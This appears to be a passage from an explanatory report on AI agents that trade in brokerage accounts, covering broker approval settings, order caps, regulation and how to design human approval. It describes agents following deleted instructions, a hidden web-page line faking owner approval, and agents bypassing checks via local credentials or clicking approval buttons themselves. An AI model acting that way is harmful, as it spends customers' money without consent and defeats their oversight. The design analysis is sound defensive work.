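| Interactive Brokers | The customer | Autonomous trading only in a separate, cash-funded part of the account |
| TradeStation | The customer | No published caps |
| Webull, hosted connection | The customer | Caps and a list of permitted shares, if the customer sets them |
| Webull, local connection | The agent | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order, unless changed |
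| Robinhood, outside agents | The agent | Separate account, no cap on order size |
| tastytrade | The agent, after a trial run of the order | $50,000 per order, unless changed |
| Public | The agent | No cap the customer can set |
| Moomoo | Depends on the customer's setting | Trades in the main account |

*Mainly from Inskip, as of November 2, 2026.*

It can be hard to tell whether a broker's trade approvals are on by default. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises approvals "turned on by default". Inskip found that they are on for Robinhood's built-in agents but off for outside agents connected through MCP. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without the customer's confirmation.

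At Interactive Brokers the agent normally drafts an order, and the customer reviews and submits it. Since October, some customers have been able to let the agent trade alone with cash they set aside. It can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. In early November, according to Inskip, customers had to approve at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks before they could let it trade alone. By December 4, Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* listed a 12-question test as an alternative. The test is quicker, but a customer who takes it may never have watched the agent work.

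Caps on single orders are also insufficient. tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes a $50,000 limit on the buying power each order can use, but ten $40,000 orders would all pass. A customer also needs a limit on the total, such as a separate account with a fixed amount of cash.

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders at once. Revoking an agent's access at Interactive Brokers does not cancel orders already in the market, so the customer has to cancel them separately.

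All three brokers make the customer responsible for the agent's orders. tastytrade's terms explicitly extend this responsibility to unattended trading, and Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades their agents execute. Robinhood also says it doesn't supervise or monitor the agents, though its support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. These terms cover who bears a loss, but they don't release a US broker from its duty to check orders under the market access rule.

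Under EU law, a firm that uses another company's trading software remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA holds that a contract can't transfer this responsibility.

### Why approval has to be outside the model

The simplest way to require approval is to tell the agent to ask before it trades, but this is also the weakest way, because the model that might make a mistake also decides whether to ask. If it misreads "sell 10 percent of my shares" as "sell all but 10 percent", it may also misread the instruction to check first. In the study by Barton and colleagues, an agent also kept following instructions that its user had deleted.

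A language model receives both its owner's instructions and documents written by other people as text, and it can confuse the two. A sentence hidden in a web page, such as "the owner has approved this purchase", might be enough to make it trade.

| Where the approval happens | Example | How an order can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's instructions | "Ask me before you trade" | The model misreads, ignores or loses the instruction |
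| In the AI app | Claude Desktop can ask permission for each action | The customer chooses "always allow" |
| In a check the agent can complete | tastytrade's trial run | The agent completes the check itself |
| In the broker's own system | Interactive Brokers' drafts | The customer approves without reading |

tastytrade's check works well for a different purpose. Before placing an order, the agent has to submit it for a trial run, which returns a code that works once and expires after 60 seconds. The code is tied to the exact order, so the agent can't test an order for one share and then send one for a thousand. But the agent requests the code and uses it, and Inskip reports that tastytrade itself says the code is not human approval. The check also doesn't cover cancellations, which can be risky if the cancelled order was there to limit a loss.

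The customer also runs tastytrade's connection software on their own computer. An agent that can read files there might find the account credentials and send orders to the broker directly, without the check. Approval therefore has to be out of the agent's reach as well as outside the model. A sound arrangement works like this:

1. The agent sends a proposal, using credentials that can't release an order.
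2. A separate program checks the proposal against the hard limits and calculates its total value.
3. The operator approves it on a device or in an app that the agent can't control.
4. The program confirms that the order is the one the operator approved, that the approval hasn't expired and that the price is still acceptable. It then releases the order once.

An agent that operates the customer's web browser can bypass the third step by pressing the approval button itself. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link such agents give them full control of the account "without any controls or limits". Confirmation on a separate phone would be safer. The fourth step matters because approvals can come late. Inskip's draft order at Interactive Brokers was valid for seven days, and the reason for a trade can disappear in that time.

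Some companies don't make clear where approval happens. When the trading software company Your Bourse connected its server to AI assistants, it didn't specify whether the server enforced approval or relied on the AI app to do so, according to Finance Magnates' *Your Bourse Opens Trade Server to AI Prompts*. Approval can also vary within one product. B2BROKER's *Full-access safety* says that the chat in its trading platform confirms each trade, but that an agent with full access can trade without confirmation.

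### Should a person approve every trade?

The industry's first argument against requiring a person to approve every order is that approval takes too long. Market makers can't wait for it, and many investors want automation for times when they aren't watching. For example, one instruction Interactive Brokers suggests is to close any position that falls 15 percent below its purchase price. If that order has to wait until the customer wakes up, it may be too late to limit the loss.

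Approving each trade also takes the customer's attention. An agent that adjusts 40 holdings every week would need 40 approvals, which would take 40 minutes a week at one minute each. Most would be routine, which encourages alert fatigue. The customer might use the time better by checking the plan once and setting firm limits on it.

Human approval is a better safeguard when the person knows the subject. Inskip asked Claude to draft an options trade that would profit if an oil fund rose to $140 within two weeks. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it gave an extra week "for the same cost". Inskip, who has worked in brokerage and trading strategy for 15 years, saw the mistake. If the fund reached $140 just before the earlier date, the later contract would be worth about $6.30 and the earlier one about $8.30. A less experienced customer would probably have approved the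 draft because the explanation sounded reasonable.

Supervisors care most about having someone who can answer for a trade. If an agent causes a large loss or disrupts a market, they need to know who authorized the agent, who set its limits and who could have stopped it. A firm can't answer these questions by pointing only to its software. FINRA's concern about reasoning that is hard to trace and Selig's question about accountability are both about identifying who is responsible.

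RTS 6 requires people to authorise the algorithm, monitor it and decide about blocked orders, but it lets the program handle everything within the limits without a person approving each trade. A firm that defers only its doubtful or very large trades to an operator fits this model, provided that someone is responsible for the rule that selects them.

The model works less well for an individual investor, who has no risk department, test environment or second person to monitor the agent. Even the ten approved trades at Interactive Brokers are a short trial, because an agent that gets one order in 20 wrong has a 60 percent chance of drafting ten correct orders in a row if its errors are independent.
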